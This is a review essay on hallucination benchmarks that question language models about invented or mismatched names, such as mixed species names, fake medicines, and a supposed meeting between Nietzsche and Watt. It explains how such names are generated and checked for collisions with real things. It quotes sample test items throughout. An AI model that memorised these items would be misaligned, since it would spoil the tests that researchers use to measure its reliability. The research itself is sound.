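# Measuring hallucination about combined or unfamiliar named entities in language models

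## What the tests measure and why invented names are useful

Large language models sometimes state specific facts that nothing supports, which researchers call hallucination. Counting hallucinations is slow because someone has to check each statement against a reliable source, and obscure subjects may not have one. One family of tests avoids most of the checking by asking about named things that do not exist. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives models prompts such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." The name has the form of a Latin species name, a genus followed by an epithet, and mixes words from the names of real species. No such animal exists, so there are no facts about it for a model to report.

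Bang and colleagues print two chatbot answers about other names of this type. Asked about *Roncus basilice*, the chatbot replies that it could find nothing specific, suggests a misspelling or a little-known term, and asks for more context. This is an abstention because it declines to give the requested information. The answer about *Psychomyiella retortus* counts as a hallucination. The chatbot replies that this appears to be a species of caddisfly, and describes caddisflies as relatives of moths and butterflies whose aquatic larvae build protective cases out of silk and sand.

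Most of the second answer is true, though. Caddisflies are related to moths, and many of their larvae build such cases. The false part is the claim that one of them is *Psychomyiella retortus*, and a reader who knows no entomology has no way to notice. So the tests grade whether an answer treats the invented thing as real, rather than grading it sentence by sentence. Jung and Gonen (2026) put the rule most bluntly in *PhantomBench*, a collection of more than 60,000 invented terms and names, where they say that any information about a concept that does not exist is a hallucination by definition.

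### Hallucination and factual error

Outside these tests, "hallucination" has no settled meaning. Bang and colleagues try to define it by what an answer should be compared with. An *extrinsic hallucination* is inconsistent with the model's training data, the text it learned from, and is neither supported nor refuted by the prompt. An *intrinsic hallucination* is inconsistent with text in the prompt, such as a document the user wants summarized. A *factual error* is inconsistent with the real world, regardless of what the training data contains.

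Bang and colleagues give the example of a question about where the latest Summer Olympics took place, as of December 2024. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers Tokyo, in 2021. This is wrong, since Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but they do not call it a hallucination because the answer is consistent with the training data. If the model answers Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, that is an extrinsic hallucination. To test for intrinsic hallucination, they supply a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and ask where the Games took place according to the document. Answering Paris is then an intrinsic hallucination, even though the Games did take place there, because it contradicts the document.

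Distinguishing hallucination from factual error, so that even a true answer can be a hallucination and a false one may not be, is useful because the two problems need different fixes. Learning to abstain when unsure makes a model hallucinate less without adding to its knowledge. A model with outdated knowledge needs newer information, which training it to be cautious would not provide. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) define hallucination differently in *HALOGEN*, a suite of nine hallucination tests. They count any stated fact that conflicts with established world knowledge or with the text provided, so the Tokyo answer would presumably be a hallucination too. They concede that "established" knowledge is open to dispute, so they name a single source of truth for each task.

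A more awkward problem with the HalluLens definition is that only a model's developer can easily apply it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), whose test *HALLUHARD* uses long conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, share the general idea but object that consistency with training data is hard to check, since many developers do not release that data. Bang and colleagues work around this by writing questions about real topics from Wikipedia articles, assuming that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia. That is reasonable for a question with a one-word answer. In a long answer, though, the model may draw on a textbook or a news site instead, so a conflict with the Wikipedia article does not show a conflict with the training data.

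In a check reported in HalluLens, annotators could not verify about 5% of 500 claims from models' long answers anywhere in Wikipedia. Some of those claims may be inventions and others may come from sources outside Wikipedia, but the method cannot separate the two. Fan and colleagues address this by making the model cite a source for each factual claim and then checking that the source exists and contains the claim. This is more convincing but takes a lot of work. Two postgraduate annotators needed around ten hours to check ten answers by hand, with a little over 120 claims in total.

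Using an invented entity avoids most of this trouble. If nothing has the name, no document can describe the entity, so a specific claim about it has no support in the training data, the prompt or the world. The definitions that give different results for Tokyo and Paris therefore give the same result for *Penapis lusitanica*. Fan and colleagues do not use invented entities themselves, but they call them a "clean test" of whether a model keeps to what it has learned.

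The argument has one gap, because a tester can have good grounds to believe that an entity does not exist without knowing that its name never occurred in the training data. The name can turn up in a novel, a typing error or a garbled web page. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses invented cities, countries, drugs and diseases, acknowledges that no one can guarantee that all such names are absent from data that outsiders cannot fully inspect.

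The risk looks small where outsiders can inspect the data. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports how often 1,000 names from each type of fact in its test, half of them real and half invented, occur in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Depending on the type of fact, the median real name occurred 112 to 1,989 times in the main part of the collection, and the median invented name occurred zero to two times. Because these are medians, a few of the invented names may well be more common.

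### Three kinds of item

The items differ in how much the tester has to know beforehand, and this largely decides how far one can trust the resulting score.

**Invented entities** require the least of the tester, who needs no answer key but must know that the names refer to nothing. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, built a test with 15 types of question, each asked about 200 invented subjects. Asked "Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems?", a model answered Golan Vekstein. Asked which country Tedoso Hall is in, a model answered the United States. For a real hall, that would be a decent guess and would sometimes be right by luck. Because Tedoso Hall is invented, no country is correct, and Lu and colleagues count any definite answer as a hallucination. If a real Tedoso Hall exists, the test will wrongly count a correct answer as a hallucination.

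**Entity pairs** are pairs of real things that a question links by a false relation. Ravichander and colleagues ask models to describe "the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt." Watt, the Scottish engineer, died in 1819, and Nietzsche was born in 1844. An answer is wrong if it confirms the meeting or otherwise goes along with the request. The tester must know that the relation is false as well as that both names are real. Ravichander and colleagues ensure this by choosing people whose lifetimes do not overlap. With two contemporaries, the tester would have to show that they never met, which historical records seldom allow.

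Pairs such as Nietzsche and Watt also test something slightly different from invented names. A model can only recognize *Penapis lusitanica* as unfamiliar, because its training data contains nothing about the name. The data probably contains a great deal about both Nietzsche and Watt, so neither name should seem unfamiliar, and to reject the question the model has to combine two sets of dates that it may well have learned. The best reply is therefore a denial that gives the dates as the reason, and "I don't know" is a weaker answer than it would be for an invented species. Ravichander and colleagues credit the idea for these questions to an example of a model hallucination in a 2023 New York Times article by Weise and Metz.

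**Rare real entities**, which exist but seldom appear in text, require the most from the tester. An answer is wrong if it disagrees with the facts, so the tester needs the correct answer to every question. Jung and Gonen note that for rare and specialized subjects, such answers are often unavailable in large numbers. Existing answer keys may also be incomplete or out of date, for example because a company has changed its chief executive. Lu and colleagues, who also tested their models on real subjects, warn that some of the answers they labeled as hallucinations may be valid alternatives or correct for a different year.

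Abstentions about real subjects are also harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues list three possible reasons for them: the subject was not in the training data; the subject was there, but the particular fact was not; or the fact was there, but the model failed to learn it. The refusal looks the same from outside in each case. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* gives this reason for preferring invented names to obscure real ones, since no one can establish whether the obscure names were in the training data.

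Researchers also disagree on what "rare" means. *TailNLG* (2026), a test of how well models put database entries into words, notes that the field has no widely accepted definition. It classifies entities partly by how many statements the database Wikidata holds about them, so the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel counts as rare and London does not. Jung and Gonen count exact matches in a public training corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and call a concept rare if it has no more than 15 matches and common if it has at least 500. Bang and colleagues estimate how prominent a subject is from the links between Wikipedia pages. These three measures may classify the same entity differently, so a result about "rare" entities under one may not hold under another.

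Despite these complications, there are two reasons to test models on real entities. First, people ask about them. A patient with an uncommon disease wants to know about that disease, and invented names are of interest mainly as a stand-in for such cases. Whether they are a good stand-in is an empirical question. Second, invented names alone cannot distinguish a careful model from a useless one. A program that replied "I have never heard of that" to every question would get a perfect score on invented names such as *Penapis lusitanica*, and only questions about real entities would show that it is useless.

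### How a test runs

In a *closed-book test*, the model answers from what it learned in training, without documents or search. The two HalluLens answers quoted earlier came from closed-book tests, and most work on invented names uses them too. These tests show whether the model can tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

In a *search-grounded test*, the model can search the web or receives documents along with the question. Fan and colleagues test some models both with and without search. Search changes what the test measures because the model must also interpret the search results, including an empty result. Under HalluLens's definitions, the retrieved pages become part of the given text, so misreporting them is an intrinsic hallucination.

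*Abstention* includes more than a flat "I don't know." Jung and Gonen sort abstentions into five types. The model may express uncertainty, suggest that the user meant some other name, ask for more context, or break the name into its parts and guess at a meaning. In the fifth type, it declines to give the requested fact but still assumes that the thing exists, for instance by saying that no date is associated with it. This reply avoids inventing a date but leaves the user believing that the thing exists.

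A *judge model* is a second language model used to label the answers, because no team can read tens of thousands of them by hand. For invented species, Bang and colleagues use the judge to label whether an answer treats the species as real. This task is much narrower than checking facts and requires no knowledge of biology, although answers that hedge can still be difficult to label.

### Why fixed lists of questions go stale

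Researchers usually publish their test questions so that others can repeat the work. The questions can then end up in the public web text that developers collect to train new models, even when the developers try to filter them out. Bang and colleagues cite evidence that this has probably happened to several widely used tests, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model trained on the answers can score well without being any more reliable.

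If a test with invented names leaks into training data, a model has no answers to learn, but it could presumably learn that certain names belong to a hallucination test. It might then decline to describe *Penapis lusitanica* and still describe another invented animal confidently and in detail. *Penapis lusitanica* has been in a public paper since April 2025, so it is probably no longer a good test question.

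The remedy is to publish the method and make new questions for each evaluation. HalluLens has no fixed test set for its new tasks, and Jung and Gonen designed their procedure so that other researchers can run it on fresh lists of real names. Invented names suit this approach well because a new batch needs no answers, only a new check that the names are unused. When Bang and colleagues regenerate their questions about real topics, they also need new correct answers, which a language model extracts from Wikipedia. Human annotators checked 250 of these answers and found 97.2% correct. The accuracy is high, but the wrong answers add some error to every score.

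Regenerating the questions means that two laboratories testing the same model will ask it different ones, so a difference between their scores might come from the questions. Bang and colleagues ran each test three times to see how much this matters. The scores varied little between runs and the ranking of the models on invented names stayed consistent, so the problem seems minor when comparing models. Someone who wants to study how a single model's answer about a single name changes over the years would still need a fixed list, and would have to keep it private.

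## Making invented names from lists of real ones

A tester who wants new questions for every evaluation needs a way to produce hundreds of invented names. Most tests start from a *seed list* of real names or categories. Recombining parts of those names gives a *mixed name*, such as *Penapis lusitanica*. The most convenient seed list is a *taxonomy*, a list that sorts names by kind, such as a database of species.

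Yin, Huang and Wan (2023) developed an earlier version of the idea in *ALCUNA*. They combined the properties of different entities of the same class into a new entity, a method modelled on heredity and variation in living things. The new entity had its own attributes, so a question about it could have a right answer. The later tests attach no facts to their invented names.

### Swapping words between species

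Bang and colleagues build MixedEntities, one part of HalluLens, entirely by recombining real names. The names of animals, plants and bacteria come from ITIS, an open database with more than 145,000 records of living things worldwide, and the names of medicines come from a public list of 250,000 products. A program that uses no language model mixes or swaps words between names in the same domain, then checks that the result is not in the source list. It makes 8,000 names, 2,000 in each of the four domains.

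A short list of real names can produce many invented ones. Swapping the epithets of *Panthera leo* (the lion) and *Canis lupus* (the wolf) gives *Panthera lupus* and *Canis leo*. In a list of 100 two-part names with no repeated genus or epithet, each genus can take any of the 99 epithets that belong to other species, which makes 100 × 99 = 9,900 swapped names. The number is smaller if names share parts. If the 100 species belong to only 40 genera, there are 40 × 100 = 4,000 combinations. Removing the 100 real names leaves 3,900.

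By the same arithmetic, 46 species would be enough for 2,000 names, since 46 × 45 = 2,070. This would make a poor test, because each genus would appear in more than 40 questions, and a model could get all of them right or wrong depending on how well it knew that genus. With a seed list the size of ITIS, the tester can use each part only once or a few times, so the 2,000 answers are closer to 2,000 separate observations.

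Besides supplying many names, a taxonomy sorts them by kind. This matters because the tester usually states in the question what kind of thing the name refers to. Suppose the program combined the oak genus *Quercus* with the wolf's epithet, *lupus*, and the tester asked about "the animal *Quercus lupus*". A model could correctly object that *Quercus* is a genus of trees, but this objection would not show whether the model can detect that the species does not exist. Drawing both words from animal names prevents this problem.

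A taxonomy also records finer groups such as families, so a tester could restrict swaps to close relatives. The invented names would be more convincing, but a swap within a family can recreate an outdated name for a real species, because biologists often move species from one genus to a related one. The lion, for instance, was once *Felis leo*. I expect swaps between distant families to carry less of this risk but produce slightly less convincing names.

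Invented species names are also convincing because they follow a standard format, which the names of festivals and bookshops lack. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) tested models on invented bacteria in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*. Their project page, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, explains that the two-part Latin format is rigid and used worldwide, so even a newly coined name looks right at a glance, and both models and human readers can mistake a well-made fake for a real species.

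The tester also chooses the domain by choosing the register, and the domain can change the score a great deal. In HalluLens, GPT-4o treated about 22% of the mixed medicine names as real, but 91% of the mixed bacteria names. Google's Gemma 2 models declined to discuss any medicine, real or invented, so their score of zero in that domain doesn't measure whether they recognized the names as unfamiliar.

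### What careless mixing spoils

Even a swap within one domain can produce a name with a grammatical error. An adjective used as an animal's epithet must agree with the genus in gender. *Psychomyiella* is feminine, so the supposed caddisfly *Psychomyiella retortus* should be *Psychomyiella retorta*. Another HalluLens example, *Cheumatopsyche cingulatus*, should end in *cingulata*. A taxonomist would notice such an error, and a model trained on many species names might reject the name because of it. In the sample answers that Bang and colleagues print, the chatbots accepted both names. One described *Cheumatopsyche cingulatus* as an earthworm, although *Cheumatopsyche* is a real genus of caddisflies.

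Epithets can also carry meaning. *Lusitanica* means "Portuguese", which would be a strange name for an animal whose genus lives only in South America. A program could avoid both problems by swapping epithets only between genera of the same gender and leaving out those that refer to places, but the list would be shorter.

Medicine names follow a looser pattern. The HalluLens examples include Trixide-H Tablet, Fluster Dex Oil and Kiwiflam Berry Transpules, where the last word is, or appears to be, the dosage form. If a swap changes only that word, a real syrup becomes a nonexistent tablet of the same drug, and most of what a model says about the tablet may be true of the syrup. Recombining the brand words makes a better test item.

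### Bacteria with one real part or none

Münch and colleagues work at the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany, among other places, and wanted to know whether models could help fill gaps in databases of microbes. Their set of invented bacteria is much smaller than MixedEntities, with 200 names, but they vary how real the names look. A program joined words, Latin roots and taxonomic endings according to four recipes, and each recipe produced 50 names:

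| Recipe | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Amber Field |
| Invented genus and invented epithet | *Solispira lumina* |
| Real genus and invented epithet | *Mycobacterium ferrum* |
| Invented genus and real epithet | *Temporibacter coli* |

HalluLens combines a real genus with a real epithet, which none of these recipes does, so the two tests complement each other. A model could easily extend what it has learned about *Mycobacterium*, the genus that includes the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, to the nonexistent *Mycobacterium ferrum*. It can't do this with *Solispira lumina*, because the genus is also invented. If the model answers as though it recognizes the first name but not the second, the familiar genus probably caused the error.

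The English pairs are a useful control because no one would expect a bacterium to be called Amber Field. Münch and colleagues asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each name, with "NA" as an option for names they did not recognize. The share of names rated as at least partly known ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst, the small model Llama 3.2 3B. Llama answered "NA" for only 16 of the 200 names, so it must have rated at least 34 of the 50 English pairs as at least partly known, and a convincing Latin form cannot explain those errors.

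Each recipe has 50 names, so one name changes its result by two percentage points, and small differences between recipes mean little. The large gap between the best and worst models does not depend on these small differences.

### Asking language models for names

No register covers every bookshop in Hong Kong, and shop names follow no pattern that a program could copy. Bang and colleagues therefore ask language models to brainstorm names for GeneratedEntities, a part of HalluLens. They start from categories rather than real names: six types of business, such as restaurants and bars, six types of event, such as natural disasters, and 25 types of product, such as headphones. They combine the business types with 90 cities and the event types with 90 countries.

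The prompts give the model a harmless reason to invent something. For a business, the user claims to be opening one in the city and to need a creative name not already used there. For an event, the user claims to be writing fiction about the country, and for a product, to be launching a brand. Each prompt includes the sentence "I want it to sound familiar." The resulting items include a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse and a printer from the brand JetPrintIMIO.

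This method might favor places that appear often in text, so Bang and colleagues sort the places into three groups by how often their names occur in a large collection of digitized books and sample from each group. This also lets them compare answers about well-known and little-known places.

A harder problem is that the model that made up the names may also be among those tested. Bang and colleagues report that models often recognize their own invented names as nonexistent, which would give that model an unfair advantage. They rotate three models from different companies, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo, with two proposing names and the third combining the proposals. Each run yields 650 names (300 businesses, 300 events and 50 product brands), for a total of 1,950 across three sets. They then search the web for each name.

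The evidence for self-recognition is mixed. When a single model supplied all the names, Mistral Nemo did best on names it had invented itself, accepting 74.62% of them as real, but its rate on the rotated sets was almost the same, at 76.12%. Llama 3.1 405B did worse on its own inventions than on those of other models. The comparison does show that the choice of model to invent the names affects the scores, which is reason enough to use several. When Bang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3 Sonnet as one of the three models inventing names, the ranking of the three models they compared stayed the same.

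### Replacing half of a term

Jung and Gonen wanted PhantomBench to include items from many fields without relying on a language model to write them. They make its two types of item in different ways. *Terms* are general concepts from a specialized field, such as nuclear chemistry. *Entities* are particular things with their own names, such as the conference Computational Methods in Systems Biology.

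To make terms, a program first collects all the words in a seed list of real terms. It then creates extra words by blending pairs of real ones. For example, it joins the beginning of "enteric" to the end of "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule". To make the blends look natural, it cuts words at common prefixes and suffixes. These are beginnings and endings that occur more than three times in the list, plus affixes from Wiktionary.

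Next, the program replaces half of the words in a real term. For example, it can turn "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". It makes two versions of every term of up to four words, one with a new first half and one with a new second half. The new words can be blends or real words from other terms, as in "levamisole dermatitis", where both words are real.

That example shows a weakness of the method for terms. Levamisole is a drug that can cause skin reactions, and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a reader could reasonably guess what "levamisole dermatitis" means. The phrase did not occur in the text collection that Jung and Gonen searched, but a model that explains it as a skin reaction to the drug has not invented much. They count a guess from a term's parts as an abstention, provided the model does not present the term as established. Proper names cause less trouble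 because facts such as when a festival began can seldom be guessed from the words in its name.

### Joining a common phrase to a rarer word

For entities, Jung and Gonen rely on the observation that many names combine a reusable frame, which they call a *structural pattern*, with a specific part, which they call a *lexical item*. In "Geneva International Music Competition", "International Music Competition" is the structural pattern and "Geneva" is the lexical item. They use frequency to tell the two apart, since a phrase that recurs in many names is probably a structural pattern and a rarer word or phrase is probably a lexical item.

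The program processes each category, such as historical events, separately. It counts all sequences of two or three words and keeps those above a threshold as patterns. The threshold depends on the number of names in the category and never exceeds 30 occurrences. Before counting, the program replaces numbers with placeholders so that a long series, such as the Winter Olympics of different years, does not dominate.

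Lexical items can be single words or longer phrases. They must occur less often than the patterns but more often than a set minimum, and the program discards any that contain numbers or function words such as "of" and "the". After looking at a first batch, Jung and Gonen also wrote rules by hand to exclude fragments such as "vs".

The program then joins the two parts. If a pattern begins or ends with an article or a preposition, the lexical item goes there, so "Battle for" and "Wagner" give "Battle for Wagner". Otherwise, the program adds an item on either side with a probability of 30%. It uses every pattern 20 times and fills the number placeholders with random digits. Four-digit numbers can go up to 2299, so an invented event could have a future year, and a model could reject it for that reason alone.

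Frequency is a rough guide to grammar, and some of the published examples are odd. "Hama Battle of Fort" probably arose because so many battles took place at a fort that the program treated "Battle of Fort" as a complete pattern, put "Hama" in front and left "Fort" without a name. "Delta Air train crash" seems to join a train crash to the first two words of Delta Air Lines. In "triathlon at the Shooting Championships", both parts come from real sports events, but no one would hold a triathlon at a shooting contest. Other names, such as "Octave of Florian" for a holiday and "Dock Hill miners' strike", are much more convincing.

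### The size and balance of PhantomBench

The seed names come from 17 source datasets, five for terms and twelve for entities. The terms cover medicine, science and law. Jung and Gonen queried Wikidata for eleven of the entity categories. A general query for events returned 300,000 entries of 841 types, which they grouped by keywords such as "election" and "festival". They added natural disasters, accidents and historical events through separate queries. The twelfth category, creative works and places, comes from PopQA, a set of questions about less popular subjects on Wikipedia. They removed people from this set for privacy reasons.

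PhantomBench has 62,411 items in total. Jung and Gonen's text gives 36,901 terms and 25,890 entities, which add up to 62,791. The rows of their table contain 25,510 entities, which fits the total, so the 25,890 in the text is probably a slip.

The items are spread very unevenly across categories. About 45% of them (28,347) come from MeDAL, a collection of medical terms, while 300 are natural disasters. Terms of all kinds make up 59%, so an average over all the items would mostly describe how a model handles invented terminology, especially medical terminology. The smaller subset of 1,200 entities, with 100 from each of the twelve categories, is better suited to studying named entities.

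### How real the names look to people

Jung and Gonen asked two fluent English speakers to rate a sample of items from 1 to 5 on plausibility and specificity. A plausible name looked realistic and well formed. A specific name seemed to refer to something definite, unlike a generic phrase such as "purple vegetable". For comparison, they used ten rare real terms and twelve rare real entities.

| | Invented | Rare real | p-value | Agreement between raters (κ) |
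|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms, plausibility | 3.89 | 3.50 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Terms, specificity | 3.06 | 3.25 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Entities, plausibility | 3.71 | 4.29 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Entities, specificity | 2.64 | 3.62 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the invented and real items did not really differ. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Jung and Gonen conclude that, by this standard, the invented entities were about as plausible as the rare real ones but clearly less specific. They say that matching the specificity of real names remains difficult.

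The result for specificity is more convincing than the one for plausibility. Invented entities scored more than half a point lower on plausibility, and with only twelve real names for comparison, a true difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The raters also agreed only moderately, and on the plausibility of terms their agreement was barely better than chance (κ = 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People without medical training may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar disease name looks real.

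Vague names may make models look somewhat better than they would on names as definite as those of real conferences. For example, "Methods in Intelligent Human", another PhantomBench item, might lead a model to output a request for clarification because the phrase is unclear, not because the model detected that no such conference exists. The test would still count this response as a success.

### Drawing names from fixed pools of words

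Lu and colleagues needed tighter control because they wanted to compare types of question. Each type of question in SyntHal, their test with 3,000 invented subjects, asks about one relation, such as a company's chief executive or a star's constellation. They began with relations from an existing set of real facts and left out two that were awkward to imitate. Pokémon evolution would have required fictional species in the style of the games, and a person's native language would have meant assigning demographic traits to invented people.

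They asked ChatGPT-5.2 once for pools of name parts, such as first names, surnames and components of company names. They then removed malformed entries, obvious references to real things and words with strong unwanted associations by hand, and froze the pools. A program draws parts at random, rejects duplicates and arranges the parts in one fixed format for each kind of entity, such as a first name and a surname for a person. Because the program uses fixed random seeds, anyone with the same pools can reproduce the list.

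The generated names range from "Busu Bobaka" to "Emily Brown". There are real people called Emily Brown, so that name is invented only in the sense that Lu and colleagues had no particular person in mind. It is hard to avoid matching real people's names when drawing from pools of ordinary first names and surnames.

How real the names look also varies by relation. Lu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate all 3,000 names on scales from 1 to 5, without web search. The average score for looking fictional was 1.15 for one relation and 4.95 for another. Such variation is expected in a set that includes both superheroes and ordinary people, but it could distort comparisons between relations. Lu and colleagues checked for this and found that the ratings did not account for their main result. However, the ratings come from a language model and may not match how the tested models interpret the names.

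For a small study, a short list may be enough. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which deals with transferring beliefs between versions of a model, uses 47 made-up entities alongside 50 real and 49 fictional ones. The made-up names include Rhaela Durcett, Delvary Systems and the Dornwick Plateau. The selection procedure drops any entity that the original model misclassifies as real or unreal, which removed five candidates, four of them made up. This is sensible in a study that needs a clear starting point, but it would be a serious mistake in a hallucination test because it would remove the made-up names that the model treats as real.

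### Choosing a procedure

| Names | Seed list | Operation | Number | Language model's part in making names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixedEntities (Bang and colleagues) | Species database and medicine list | Swap words between real names | 8,000 | None |
| GeneratedEntities (Bang and colleagues) | Types of business, event and product, with places | Brainstorm, then combine | 1,950 | Writes every name |
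| PhantomBench (Jung and Gonen) | 17 datasets of terms and names | Replace half a term, or join a pattern to a lexical item | 62,411 | None |
| SyntHal (Lu and colleagues) | Pools of name parts | Draw parts and arrange them in a fixed format | 3,000 | Writes the pools once |
| Invented bacteria (Münch and colleagues) | English words, Latin roots, real genera and epithets | Join two parts by one of four recipes | 200 | None |

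Swapping words in a taxonomy takes by far the fewest resources. It needs a public database and a short program, and the same database can be used for a first check of the names. SyntHal takes more work at the start, since someone has to review the pools, but making new names then takes almost no extra work. Brainstorming requires calls to several models and a web search for each name. PhantomBench needs no model to make its names, but checking them against a very large text collection takes a lot of storage. Jung and Gonen suggest web search as an alternative for smaller sets.

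The procedure that takes the least work also applies to the fewest kinds of entity, because few things have names as regular as those of species. GeneratedEntities covers 37 types of business, event and product, and changing a word in the prompt adds a new type. PhantomBench can use any seed list long enough to contain recurring phrases, but it has no invented people. SyntHal includes invented people, companies, landmarks, products, stars and superheroes.

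If a language model writes the names, scores may partly reflect which model wrote them. SyntHal limits this risk because ChatGPT supplied only the parts of the names, a program combined them, and the main experiments tested models from other developers. Recombining real names avoids the risk altogether. Jung and Gonen also object that relying on models limits how far a test can grow, but this argument seems weaker now that models can produce names so easily.

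Plausibility is harder to compare because no one has had the same raters judge names from all these procedures. All 13 models in HalluLens accepted mixed names as real more often than brainstormed ones. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed names and 19% of the brainstormed ones. Mixing may produce more convincing names, but the kind of entity could also explain the gap, since the mixed names are species and medicines while the brainstormed ones are mostly businesses and events. Models may accept obscure species more readily than obscure businesses. Separating the two explanations would require brainstormed species names and mixed business names, with the same questions asked about each.

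## Checking that an invented name belongs to nothing real

Tests with invented names can do without an answer key only if the names refer to nothing real. If a name belongs to something real, the test counts a correct description as a hallucination, and the final score doesn't reveal this *collision*. Testers therefore search for the names before using them. No search can prove that something does not exist, so testers have to consider where a real thing of that kind would have left a trace, which is different for a beetle than for a bookshop.

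### Species that one database lacks

Bang and colleagues look up each mixed name in the database that supplied its parts, and say this makes an internet search unnecessary. For species, the database is ITIS, which agencies in the United States, Canada and Mexico maintain with other partners. The lookup is fast, and it can catch outdated names such as *Felis leo* because the database includes names of "any rank, any usage", according to ITIS.

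A valid species can be missing from ITIS. Bang and colleagues describe the database as holding over 145,000 records, which is hard to reconcile with ITIS's *Data Development History*, according to which ITIS started in 1996 with 208,458 scientific names and had more than 993,000 by June 2026. Those names include genera, families and synonyms, so the number of species must be lower. Plata and Bánki (2025), in *Catalogue of Life 2025*, report more than 2.2 million living species in a catalogue that combines ITIS with many other lists.

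Global Names, an index of biological names, allows a fairer comparison because it counts records from both. In autumn 2026, Global Names' *Integrated Taxonomic Information System* listed 993,426 records from ITIS, and its *Catalogue of Life* listed 5,432,444 from the fuller catalogue. So at least 4.4 million names, about 82% of the larger list, are missing from ITIS and would be mistaken for invented names if checked there alone. Even the larger list probably covers only a little over 80% of known species.

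Most swaps join two words that no biologist has ever put together. The risk of reusing an existing name is probably highest when a swap pairs a large genus with a common epithet, such as *gracilis* ("slender"). Checking the 6,000 mixed species names in HalluLens against the Catalogue of Life would show how often swaps produce existing names.

Any list also goes out of date. Biologists described an average of more than 16,000 new species a year between 2015 and 2020, according to research by John Wiens and colleagues reported in Good Good Good's *16,000 new species are discovered every year*. The chance that one of them is given a particular invented name is tiny, but a tester who reuses an old list should check it again.

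### A "worldwide" medicine list that looks Indian

For medicines, Bang and colleagues use a public list that they say covers 250,000 drugs from manufacturers worldwide. Ajay A (2024), in *Medicines Side-effects and their Substitutes*, analysed the list and found 248,218 rows but only 222,825 distinct names.

The claim of worldwide coverage comes from the list's own description, which is reproduced in Baselight's *250k Medicines Usage, Side Effects And Substitutes*. For the active ingredients, the description refers readers to an earlier dataset from the same publisher, described in its title as a dataset of Indian medicines. That dataset, also on Baselight, includes companies such as Sun Pharmaceutical, Cipla and Abbott India. The first two products in the later list, Augmentin 625 Duo Tablet and Azithral 500 Tablet, also appear in a list of Indian medicines on Hugging Face, a site for sharing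 models and data. This evidence isn't conclusive, but the later list probably consists mainly of products sold in India. If so, a mixed name could pass the check even if it belongs to a medicine sold only in Brazil or Poland.

Many entries include a strength, so an exact comparison would not match "Augmentin Duo Tablet" with "Augmentin 625 Duo Tablet". A tester can avoid this smaller problem by removing the numbers from both names before comparing them.

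*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* describes a broader screen for invented drug and disease names. Its program builds names from letter patterns, so a new "drug" could happen to be an ordinary word or an existing product. The researchers therefore check the names against several English word lists and biomedical resources, and remove any matches.

### Searching the web for shops and events

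Bang and colleagues check their 1,950 brainstormed names with the search engine Brave and keep only those it does not find. A web search covers far more kinds of thing than a species database, but it still misses real things such as a small shop with no web page, a Hong Kong shop that appears online only under its Chinese name, or a village festival recorded only on a poster.

Search engines also return pages about similar names and about different things with the same name. Storyhouse, the invented Hong Kong bookstore, shares its name with a real arts centre in Chester, England. The test question still works because it specifies a bookstore in Hong Kong, but "What is Storyhouse?" would have a real answer. The tester therefore has to search for the name together with the kind of thing and the place, and someone has to decide whether each result describes the same thing.

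A person can check every name on a short list. For *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, the researchers searched the web for each made-up entity and found no match. Reading the search results for tens of thousands of names would be impractical.

### Searching a text collection

Jung and Gonen check the names in PhantomBench against Dolma, the 2.3-trillion-token corpus that they also use to measure rarity. Dolma combines 15 sources, including web pages, academic papers, books and computer code. Their search tool, Infini-gram, finds exact word sequences and is case-sensitive, so they search for each name as generated, in all capitals, in title case and in lower case. They discard the name if any version occurs even once.

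This rule is strict about names that occur in the corpus, but it can miss a name that is worded slightly differently there. A search for "levamisole dermatitis" would not find "levamisole-induced dermatitis". Capitalization can still prevent a match. If title case means capitalizing every word, none of the four versions would match a headline that read "Triathlon at the Shooting Championships", with lowercase "at" and "the". Jung and Gonen point out that real things may be missing from the corpus and that its text ends in 2023, so a festival founded in 2024 would pass.

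Their own data suggest that the first of these gaps matters. To compare invented names with real ones, they found 100 real festivals that each appear at most 15 times in all of Dolma. If that many real festivals appear so rarely, others probably don't appear at all.

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* also reports counts for a much smaller part of the Pile, its validation set. The median invented name never occurs there, but the median real name occurs only zero to two times, depending on the type of fact. Absence from such a small collection is therefore weak evidence that a name belongs to nothing real. The researchers had too many names to check individually, so they checked samples of 1,000. This is a reasonable way to check the procedure that generates the names, but any invented names outside the samples that match real ones remain in the test.

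### Allowing for near matches

Lu and colleagues gave more attention to near matches when they audited the 3,000 questions in SyntHal. For every invented subject, they looked for a Wikipedia article with that exact title, searched Wikipedia for the name in quotation marks, and searched the names and alternative names in Wikidata. They then calculated how similar the invented name was to each candidate, ignoring capitals, accents and punctuation, and labelled the name "ambiguous" if a similarity was above 0.93.

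The audit classified 2,995 questions as clean, three as ambiguous and two as matched. All five flagged questions involve superheroes. Captain Lake and Captain Lara matched existing names, Captain Sali was close to Captain Salim, and Captain Kasi, which appears in two questions, was close to Captain Käsig.

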